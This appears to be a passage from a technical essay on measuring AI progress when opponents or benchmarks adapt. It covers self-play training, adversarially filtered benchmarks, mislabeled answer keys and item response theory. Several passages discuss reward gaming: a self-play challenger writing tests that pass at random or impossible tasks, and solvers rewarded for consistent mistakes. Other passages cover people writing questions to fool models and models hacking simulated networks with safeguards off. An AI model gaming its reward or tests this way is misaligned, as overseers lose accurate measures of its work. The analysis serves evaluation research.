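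Two populations that adapt to each other can keep improving against their current opponent and still end up where they started. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, and one mostly plays paper. The other does better by switching to scissors, which gives the first a reason to switch to rock, and so on until both return to their original strategies. In Cartlidge and Bullock's simulation of this game (*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, 2004), a full cycle took about 40 generations.

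Cliff and Miller expected their method to reveal such cycles as regular bands in a chart of wins and losses against earlier opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published charts, and none had regular bands. Eight showed steady progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular, tartan-like pattern. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random changes in strategy can also produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. The charts are therefore better at showing steady progress than at explaining its absence.

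Historical progress can also come from specializing in beating old opponents. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against an archive of the best opponents from every past generation. They kept getting better against the archive but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without one. Researchers can measure global progress by testing robots against unfamiliar opponents from a separate run of the experiment.

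Simione and Nolfi's own predator and prey robots evolved for 150,000 generations. At regular intervals, the program tested robots against all 80 opponents in the other population, including those they hadn't trained against, and removed the robots that did well only against their training opponents. The predators' average score against prey of the same generation fell over the run, although their ability rose. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey of their own generation, and later predators generally did better against the final prey than earlier predators did.

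The robots' hidden progress depended on the algorithm used to evolve them. When Simione and Nolfi used a standard algorithm that did not remove specialists, they found no sign of historical or global progress, even after the same number of generations. Competitors whose scores stay flat are therefore not necessarily improving.

### Tron against a changing public

Cliff and Miller's method requires old opponents, which are easy to save in a simulation but not when they are people. Funes, Sklar and colleagues faced this problem in the late 1990s, when they let the public play Tron online against evolving programs. Each player in Tron leaves a wall behind as it moves and loses if it crashes. The programs with the best records against people stayed in the game, and new ones kept arriving from a separate population of programs that evolved by playing each other.

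People played 22,494 games in two months, according to notes on the project's 1997 report, and the programs' win rate rose from 28% to 35%. The increase could have come from better programs or weaker visitors. Researchers couldn't bring back the early visitors to play the later programs. Funes's *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness* considers keeping a few old programs in the game for comparison, but most people would have played them only a few times, and the site would have had to keep weak opponents.

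The first method for choosing programs gave a program points for doing better against a person than the average program did against the same person, and took points away for doing worse. But the points added up over a program's lifetime, so a program that was slightly above average and had played hundreds of people could outrank a newcomer that had won every game.

Funes replaced the points with a statistical rating based on results between pairs of players, similar to the one LMArena uses for language models. A win against a strong player raises a program's rating more than a win against a weak one. Programs that never played each other can still be compared if they played some of the same people, or if the people they played are linked through other opponents. Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that, by this measure, the programs as a group went from playing worse than 70% of people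 to ranking among the top 5%.

The new rating also improved the choice of programs. In *New Fitness Measure for the Main Population*, Funes finds that selection under the old system produced no gains between about game 170,000 and game 220,000. The programs' performance rose again after he began choosing the 90 with the highest new ratings, while the human players' combined performance stayed about the same. Better newcomers had begun arriving before the change, so they don't explain the whole pattern.

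A rating of this kind corrects for who plays whom, but it still needs an assumption about how players change. If regular players improve along with the programs and the model treats their ability as constant, it will underestimate the programs' progress. The players also need to be representative. The programs sent to play people had all done well against other programs, but *Distribution of Players* shows that their results against people ranged from very bad to very good, so some of their progress was specific to playing other programs.

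### Other explanations for a flat or falling rate

Developers can save language models and their tasks, so they can use Cliff and Miller's method directly. Suppose a challenger aims for a 50% success rate, and both the solver's ability and the difficulty of the tasks rise by one unit of log-odds in each round. Testing every version of the solver on every round's tasks would give these success rates:

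| | Round 1 tasks | Round 2 tasks | Round 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver after round 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Solver after round 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Solver after round 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The training record contains only the diagonal, which is always 50%. The other cells show that later solvers are better and later tasks are harder.

Faulty tasks can produce the same diagonal without any progress. Wei and colleagues point out that a challenger allowed to write its own tests could write one that passes at random with whatever probability earns the highest reward. The success rate would be on target, but the solver would learn nothing. If all the tasks in the example were coin tosses, every cell would be 50%. Requiring tests to give the same result each time wouldn't fully solve this, because a test could calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. Wei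 and colleagues present this as a theoretical risk, and a challenger may never discover such a strategy.

Impossible tasks are harder to recognize than random ones. If half of the round 3 tasks in the example had no correct solution, the last column would fall to about 6%, 13% and 25%, as if those tasks had become harder. Unlike a chess player, who can't win by making the position meaningless, a challenger can win by writing a meaningless question.

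Lu and colleagues' system checks each question by giving the solver the documents that the challenger found, and discards the question if the solver still can't answer it. They found that training hardly helped without this check. On three general question sets, the starting model averaged 48.2, compared with 49.5 after training without the check and 60.0 after training with it. On four sets that need several steps of reasoning, the averages were about 36.5, 36.7 and 41.6, respectively.

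Even this check can let bad questions through. A challenger that has found five biographies could generate the question "Which person was born first?" without identifying the five people. The solver can answer when given those biographies, but not when it has to search the whole collection. Lu and colleagues therefore added four unrelated documents to the check, which makes such questions less likely to pass.

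Narrow tasks are a different problem, because the solver does improve, but only at one skill. Suppose a challenger strings multiplication problems together, and the solver has to get them all right. If it gets each problem right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of seven about 21% of the time. If it improves to 90%, the challenger can keep the completion rate at about 21% by using chains of 15. Later solvers would do better on old chains, so the table would look like general progress unless the solvers were also tested on other skills, where they may have learned little.

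Kwan and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the rules that kept tasks specific and tied to a source document. The challenger gradually shifted to generic tasks that still earned middling scores, which gave the challenger a high reward. By round 3, the solver's average on the fixed tests had fallen to 37.4, slightly below its starting value.

Cycling would show up in the lower left of the table. If the challenger moves from one kind of task to another and the solver forgets the first, then after round 3 the solver might do well on tasks from round 2 but badly on those from round 1. If the challenger then returns to the first kind, the training rate will fall and then recover as the solver relearns the old skill. Keeping some earlier tasks in the training set could prevent this, though a solver trained on too many might specialize in them, as the robots did with their archive.

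The solver itself can also get worse. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, reached their best scores on fixed tests in the second round and then declined. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so a solver that makes the same mistakes more consistently can earn a higher reward while giving more wrong answers. In the paper's own method, also called J-Zero, a separate model judges the answers and learns along with the challenger and solver. The solver kept improving for ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones.

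Training the judge makes the training score even harder to interpret, because the same answer to a task can get a different score in a later round. Fixed tests avoid that problem, but Chu and colleagues also used their fixed tests to choose the best version of each model. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, so the peak scores may be slightly too high. A second set of tests, not used for that choice, would give a fairer estimate.

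## Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Like the challenger in self-play, people who build tests for AI models often look for tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything on it correctly. They can pay people to write questions that fool a particular model, collect questions from experts and keep only those that leading models get wrong, or replace the whole test with a harder version. Each of these methods lowers current models' scores without any change in the models.

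### Writing questions to fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write questions that a language model would get wrong. The task, natural language inference, is to read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three answers, and had to write a statement that fitted the answer but the model would misjudge. The writer saw the model's response immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. At least two other people then checked each statement that the model misjudged.

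The researchers collected questions in three rounds. Before rounds two and three, they trained a stronger model, partly on the questions collected so far, and made it the new target. Each round's test contains only questions that the round's target answered incorrectly and that passed the check.

The share of questions that fooled the target, a kind of attack success rate, fell from 18% in round one to 8% in round two and 9% in round three, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages, the only source in the first two rounds, it fell to 7% in round three. Writers also took longer to find a question that fooled the model, averaging 5.6 minutes for Wikipedia passages in round three, compared with 3.3 in round one. If the writers were equally good throughout, the models had probably become harder to fool. The higher limit on attempts may explain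 part of the drop in success rate, because it let writers make more failed attempts on the most difficult passages.

A model's score on a finished test is harder to interpret. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models, BERT and the newer RoBERTa, after training on different rounds of questions. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model and the rounds it trained on | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
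|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa, none | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, rounds 1–2 (target in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

After training on round 1, RoBERTa scores almost 25 points higher than BERT on the round 1 test but 13 points lower on the round 2 test. It does worse on round 2 because people wrote those questions to fool it, not because it is the weaker model. Training on round 1 even appears to make RoBERTa worse at round 2, since the writers were trying to fool a version with that training.

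RoBERTa's score on the round 2 test rises from 19.3 to 44.3 once it trains on round 2 questions. Part of that gain comes from learning, and part comes from the retrained model no longer being the target. BERT gives a cleaner comparison, since it was the target only in round 1. Training on round 2 questions raised its score on the round 3 test by about four points, to the level of guessing.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a website where anyone could try to fool current models at four language tasks. In their first results, people fooled the models with 33% to 44% of examples, depending on the task. For hate speech detection, they also tested models from different rounds on each round's examples. The later models did best on every round, while each new round was harder for the models it targeted. Cliff and Miller look for the same pattern in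 simulated evolution, and here it suggests that both the models and the people trying to fool them had improved. But the later models had trained on examples from the earlier rounds, so the gains may not extend to hate speech in general.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand experts wrote questions in their own fields, and an automatic check tried each question on up to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. After human review, 2,500 became the public test.

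On the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design". GPT-4o's 2.7% doesn't measure the share of expert-level questions the model can answer, because the check had removed those it answered correctly.

This kind of filter lowers the scores of the models used in it more than those of other models. Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both get the same 400 right, each gets another 200 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 200. A test builder then keeps only the 400 questions that A fails.

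| | 400 questions kept | 600 questions dropped | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, used as the filter | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 67% | 60% |

If B comes out a year after A, scores on the test will rise from 0% to 50%, even though B is no better than A. B does worse than A on the dropped questions, which would reveal this, but test builders usually don't publish those questions.

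Part of a later gain can also be *regression to the mean*, the return to normal after a lucky or unlucky result. The same effect makes red-teamers' saved attacks seem to weaken. Here, the filter keeps some questions that a model failed only through bad luck. o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam, even though it had previously failed every short-answer question. Some of that score may come from multiple-choice questions, which the filter kept even if one model answered correctly. Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to this kind of noise and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

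Running the filter models again, as Phan and colleagues did, gives a fairer baseline. But it doesn't help model A in the example, which lacks the same knowledge on every run. The penalty can be small if the questions are hard for all models. Grok 2 wasn't part of the exam's filter but scored only 3.0%, a lower score than three of the models that were.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how a model's rank changes when that model is used to filter the test. They filtered four existing language tests with each of 18 models in turn. Their algorithm repeatedly drops the questions that simple classifiers built on the filtering model usually get right. They then ranked all 18 models on each filtered test. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, a model typically dropped several places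 when it had been the filter, and none rose.

The ranking of the other models also depended on which model was used as the filter. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores that close together, a few questions can change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues suggest that using a varied group of filter models might make the results fairer, and they recommend against judging a test's difficulty by the filter models' own scores.

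### Replacing the test with a harder one

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In version 2, the test taker works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Version 3 uses small interactive games without instructions. The makers choose new kinds of puzzle with current models' weaknesses in mind, but a puzzle can be included even if a particular model solves it, unlike a question in Humanity's Last Exam.

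*ARC-AGI-2*, a May 2025 paper by François Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Version 3 opened in March 2026 with leading models scoring under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on its standard setup, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

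On a chart of these scores over time, the line for version 2 would rise from 3% to 95.8%. A line for whichever version was newest at the time would match it until March 2026, then drop below 1% and climb to between 70% and 79% by November. Someone comparing only the 3% from May 2025 with the scores at version 3's launch would think that models had got slightly worse in ten months.

Treating the scores as chances of success gives a rough response ratio. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the log-odds of success on version 2 rose by 6.6. The log-odds on the newest version rose by 4.3, from o3's 3% on version 2 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on version 3. The switch to version 3 therefore hid about a third of the gain, a response ratio of about 0.35. Over the first ten months the ratio was above 1, because the score on the newest version fell. The calculation assumes that both versions test the same ability,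 which is doubtful because one has static grids and the other has games. A proper comparison needs tasks that appear in both versions or models tested on both.

The test setup also affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on version 3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and nearly 30 points of that score depended on the setup. A low score at launch can also mean that the new tasks are faulty. The ARC Prize Foundation partly ruled this out for version 3 by showing that people could solve every game in it.

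The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability changed just as quickly in 2026. The institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. That network had no planted weakness, and the models did original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

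The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the hardest network, while the later model always did. These results alone show an improvement at a fixed task, but not how large it was, because a model that always fails could be close to succeeding or nowhere near it, and one that always succeeds might manage much harder networks. The network was also easier than a real one, because nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards.

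### How filters collect wrong answer keys

A model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. A filter that selects questions the model fails can't separate these from questions that are too hard for it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model is marked wrong on all of them. A test builder who keeps every question the model fails will keep all 30, and they will make up a larger share of the benchmark as models improve and fail fewer of the other 970.

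| Share of sound questions the model fails | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 291 | 30 | 9% |
| 10% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 3% | 29 | 30 | 51% |

Every row starts with the same pool of questions, but a better filter model leaves fewer sound ones, so faulty questions make up a larger share of the test. A perfect model would score only 49% on the last test. Scores would rise from zero to that level and then stop, and people might conclude that the remaining questions were too hard for AI.

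Old benchmarks already have this problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) inspected the questions that leading models missed on fifteen tests that most people considered solved. On most of the tests, more than half of the failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. A new benchmark made from those failures would be mostly faulty. The real failures still matter, because on most of the cleaned-up tests no model got everything right, and several models misread simple sentences. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink", and most of the models misidentified what "it" referred to.

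*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) is the largest study of the effect. It uses ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph. Two separate groups of researchers have had people recheck the labels of its 50,000 validation images, so researchers can filter the images and count how many of those that remain are mislabeled. By the main recheck, 11.1% of all the images have a wrong label. The share is 28% among the images that a single standard classifier gets wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

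The 66-classifier filter kept about a fifth of the mislabeled images and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. The simple example assumes that the filter keeps every mislabeled image, but this one removed most of them because at least one classifier often gave the same wrong label, perhaps after learning similar mistakes from its training data. Only 11% of the images it kept were correctly labeled pictures of one object that no classifier could name, which is what a test builder wants.

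Not all filtered benchmarks end up this way. For ImageNet-A, the builders kept photographs that a classifier got wrong, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's audit, an annotator found wrong labels in about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The filter was also less strict than it looked, because the classifier could choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial NLI*, where people checked every question the model got wrong, an expert found problems in only 3% to 4% of a sample. People who check questions after filtering can therefore remove many of the faulty ones, if they can tell whether an answer is right.

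The answers in Humanity's Last Exam are difficult to check. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, though the organizers later offered rewards for finding errors and had students work through a sample. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions using experts and AI models. They accepted 668 as written, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the repairs changed only the explanation, and many of the unsettled questions may be fine, so these figures don't show that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

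The corrections still raised scores substantially. On text questions whose wording or answer had changed, models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Across all text questions, they rose by 8 to 12 points. Comparing the two increases suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a flaw that affected scoring. No model overtook another, but the gap between the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed from 15.5 to 11.8 points.

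Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the original text questions and 48% on the corrected set, so faulty questions account for most of the shortfall. However, Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair the errors, which may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give. Clarifying a question can also make it easier.

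Nobody rechecked the questions that the exam's filter rejected, so we can't tell how many of the errors are due to the filter. But filtering could have produced a high error rate even if few attempts had wrong answer keys. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the questions that went on to human review. This is only a rough guide, because the attempts include revised versions of the same question.

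### When more rounds stop helping

Dynabench's designers hoped that repeated rounds of questions would keep producing better models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyzed mathematically when this would happen. In their setup, developers begin each round by training a model on the current data, with an error rate within a small number ε of the best possible on those data. People then find all the cases of interest that the model gets wrong. The organizers mix these with the starting data and the errors from earlier rounds to make the data for the next round. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer.

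If ε is zero and a perfect solution exists, three rounds are enough. Each model avoids all the mistakes of the earlier ones, so no two models make the same mistake and the majority vote of the three is always right.

If the error allowance ε is above zero, three rounds reduce the error rate to roughly ε², provided that the starting data resemble the cases of interest. With ε at 10%, that is on the order of 1%. But Shirali and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no number of further rounds will bring the error rate below ε²/8, because later models can forget what earlier ones learned. After nine rounds of equal mixing, for example, the starting data and the nine sets of errors each make up a tenth of the total. A model with a 10% error allowance can then get every case in one of these sets wrong, including cases that an earlier model had learned to get right.

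They also simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a set of language questions, after removing every item that a reference model got wrong so that a perfect score was possible. The error rate fell at first, then leveled off above zero. A more elaborate design, which runs three rounds three times and combines the three resulting groups by vote, reduces the error to roughly ε³, on the order of 0.1% in the example, but it needs nine rounds of data collection in a fixed order.

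Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose a share δ of the cases have random labels. No model can learn to predict these, so people searching for errors keep finding them. If δ is larger than ε, these cases soon become a substantial part of the data and remain so for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Models trained on that data may then do badly on ordinary cases with correct labels. Guo measured the same enrichment, but here it affects training as well as scores.

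The theory is about whether a changing benchmark leads to better models, not whether its scores measure them well. It describes developers who train only on the benchmark's data, so it doesn't predict a stall on Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI, whose scores reflect everything else developers do to improve their models. The ε²/8 limit is also a worst case, so a real series of rounds could do better.

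### What a test of failures leaves out

The case for adversarial questions is that ordinary tests can make models look more capable than they are. Kiela and colleagues point out that models that outscored humans on standard language tests still failed simple examples. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when a model will be part of a critical system. People trying to fool a model can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

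There is some evidence that such questions are also good for training. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had three groups of writers produce questions about ten passages of text over 20 rounds. The first group saw no model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers trained models on each group's questions, then tested them on about 1,000 new questions that experts had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, training on the first group's questions worked best. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's questions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's.

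This is a good reply to the worry that adversarial questions are too odd to be useful, at least when there are many rounds. The questions in the third group were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. But ten passages are a small sample, and questions that are good for training may still make a poor test.

A test made only of questions that models fail doesn't cover ordinary tasks. Suppose a filter keeps 2% of user requests, all of which the old model fails. If a new model succeeds on half of them, its overall success rate rises by one percentage point. A loss of about one point on the other 98% would cancel that gain, and the test wouldn't detect the loss. Kiela and colleagues accept that relying only on adversarial questions risks producing unnatural data, and they recommend combining them with ordinary ones. They think the best way to measure progress is probably to test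 models on every past round of adversarial questions and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that nobody can compare scores on a test that keeps changing. They note that yearly machine-translation competitions also change their tests, and that researchers accept that scores from different years aren't comparable. Accepting this works for ranking the models entered in one year, but not for measuring progress between years. Their plan to let developers upload working models would help more, since the site could then run old models on new questions.

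Test builders could also save a random sample of the questions their filter drops. In the example of models A and B, B's 50% on the kept questions looked like a large improvement. But B scored 67% on the dropped questions, which made up 60% of the pool, so its overall score was 60%, the same as A's. A few hundred dropped questions, which the builders have already paid for, would be enough for a rough correction.

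## Tests that score answers by question difficulty

Some computer-based school and licensing exams give candidates a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. After a few dozen questions, both strong and weak candidates will have answered roughly half correctly, so examiners can't use that share to rank them. They instead report an estimate of ability, which is higher if the same number of correct answers came on harder questions.

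These *computerized adaptive tests* are designed to have a response ratio of about 1. They can still measure ability because the examiners have already estimated the difficulty of every question from earlier candidates' answers.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

An *item response model* is a statistical model that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The logistic model is the simplest kind. A common extension gives each question not only a difficulty but also a *discrimination*, written a:

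P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, written as a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a is 2, a test taker one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and one who is one unit below it has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of who is better.

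Suppose model A correctly answers half of the questions at difficulty 0, and model B correctly answers half of those at difficulty 2. Both have a success rate of 50%, but A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. On a question at difficulty 1 with a discrimination of 1, A would succeed about 27% of the time and B about 73%.

Statisticians measure how much an answer helps them estimate ability by the question's *information*, which is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance of a correct answer. Information is highest when P is 50%, which happens when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right provides only about a fifth as much. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, the standard error is 0.2 for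 a hundred questions whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and 0.46 for a hundred that the model has a 95% chance of getting right.

Choosing well-matched questions requires an estimate of the test taker's ability, which is what the test is meant to measure. The program therefore starts with a provisional estimate and updates it after each answer, each time choosing the unused question that gives the most information at the current estimate. Suppose it starts with the assumptions that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that every question has a discrimination of 1. The first question has difficulty 0. A correct answer moves the estimate to 0.4, so the next question has difficulty 0.4. A second correct answer moves the estimate to 0.74, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate, and the program can stop when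 the standard error is small enough.

### Adaptive tests for language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to six existing benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 copies of each saved at different points in its training.

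The first of the three methods compared picks questions at random and reports the share answered correctly. The second also picks at random but reports estimated ability. The third reports estimated ability too, but adapts its choice of questions to the model. *Rank error* is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another meant to test the same skill. *Fluctuation* is how much a model's score jumps between successive copies saved during training, relative to the score's overall change. Lower values are better for both measures.

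| | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from taking question difficulty into account. With 500 questions, this does not reduce the fluctuations, which fall by half only when the questions also adapt to the model.

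The adaptive test also showed progress that was not visible in the raw rate. In the last 30% of one model's training, its share of correct answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, wavered around the same high level, while its estimated ability kept rising to the end. The questions had not been made harder, but most had become too easy to show a gain, and the adaptive test used its 500 questions on the ones that still could.

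Adaptive selection also largely avoided mislabeled questions, which usually have low discrimination because they separate strong models from weak ones poorly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

That protection probably weakens for models stronger than the 102. If none of the 102 could answer a question, the item response model can't show whether the question is slightly too hard for them, is far too hard, or has a wrong answer key. Hofmann and colleagues point out that such questions all get about the same maximum difficulty, and that a better model will quickly reach them. They recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with newer models' results. Until then, an adaptive test of the best current model may consist largely of questions of unknown difficulty, some of which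 will have wrong answer keys.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, extended the method to six safety benchmarks with 100 to 11,435 prompts each. Here a "correct" answer is a safe one, and ability is the tendency to respond safely. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the prompts on the rest, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the ten as the full benchmark did. Wherever the short test could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, it needed at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, it needed 99.9% fewer. They also found fixed subsets of prompts that worked for all models and were 80% to 99.8% smaller than the full benchmarks.

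On one of the benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. On 1,000 prompts, a model that scores 95.7% gives 43 unsafe answers, while one that scores 99.9% gives only one. The first model is clearly less safe on these prompts, but it is hard to say by how much, because the second might have given no unsafe answers or three on another run, and its ability estimate would then change a lot.

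A short test that reproduces a benchmark's ranking also has that benchmark's faults. One of the six benchmarks, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. It counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that knows no biology can get a high safety score. Because the prompts were all written in advance, none of the six benchmarks includes an attacker who responds to a model's defenses.

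### Where the questions lie on the scale

How much a benchmark score changes with a model's ability depends on how many of the questions have a difficulty near that ability. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 2. On a benchmark with every question at difficulty 1, its score rises from 27% to 73%. On a benchmark with the same average difficulty but half of the questions at −4 and half at 6, its score rises only from 49% to 51%.

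In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the questions in 25 popular benchmarks are spread across difficulty. For most of the benchmarks, they estimated each question's difficulty by running 12 models of very different sizes on it up to 32 times. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In ten of the 25, the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the range on average to be evenly spread. Scores on those benchmarks mostly reflect performance in the crowded part of the range, so two models that differ elsewhere can look tied. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread only as a default when nobody knows which difficulties matter in practice.

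They also proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that has no questions, no number of repeated runs is guaranteed to detect the gain. But the formula they used to place the questions rules out such a gain, because it assumes that greater ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty. If the formula holds, a gap weakens the signal, as in the example above, but does not hide it entirely. Their program for filling gaps rewrites existing questions to a target difficulty. Adding three questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

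### Why a new test needs a link to the old one

All of these methods depend on difficulty estimates, which come from earlier models' answers. When test builders replace the questions and only new models take the new version, the two versions have no questions or models in common that could link their scales.

If last year's model got half of last year's questions right and this year's model gets half of this year's right, at least two explanations fit these results equally well.

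| | Old model's ability | Old questions | New model's ability | New questions | Old model on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Two units of progress | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12% |

Both accounts predict the two 50% scores exactly. Any other account that adds the same constant to every ability and every difficulty on the new version would too, because the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. More questions or more new models would make the estimates within each version more precise, but would not help decide between the accounts. The same problem arises when inferring ability from a success rate without knowing the response ratio. Item response models solve it within a test, but not between two tests that share no questions or test-takers.

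Statisticians say that the difference between the versions is not *identified*, because different values of it fit the data equally well. The unit of the scale is not identified either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Giving the old model the new test would show which of the two accounts is right, and the last column of the table lists the score expected under each. If the old model scores 12%, the new questions are two units harder than the old ones and the new model is two units better than the old one. If it scores 50%, there has been no progress.

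### Anchors

An old model that takes the new test serves as an anchor, as last year's model can for red-teamers. A set of old questions that the new model also answers serves the same purpose. Human exams mostly rely on shared questions, because a person who sat the exam ten years ago has learned and forgotten things since, while a saved model has not changed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this stability to calibrate large benchmarks in pieces. The same models answer every piece, which is rarely practical with people, and their results put all the pieces on one scale.

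One anchor gives a rough link. If the old model in the example answers 100 new questions and gets 12% right, the estimated gain of two units could be off by about 0.6 units in either direction. An anchor is also useful only if its ability is fairly close to the new questions' difficulty. A model six units below that difficulty would get one question in 400 right, so its score would be near zero whether the gap was six units or nine.

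A long series of tests therefore needs a chain of links, each connecting one version to the next through models that took both, and errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.6.

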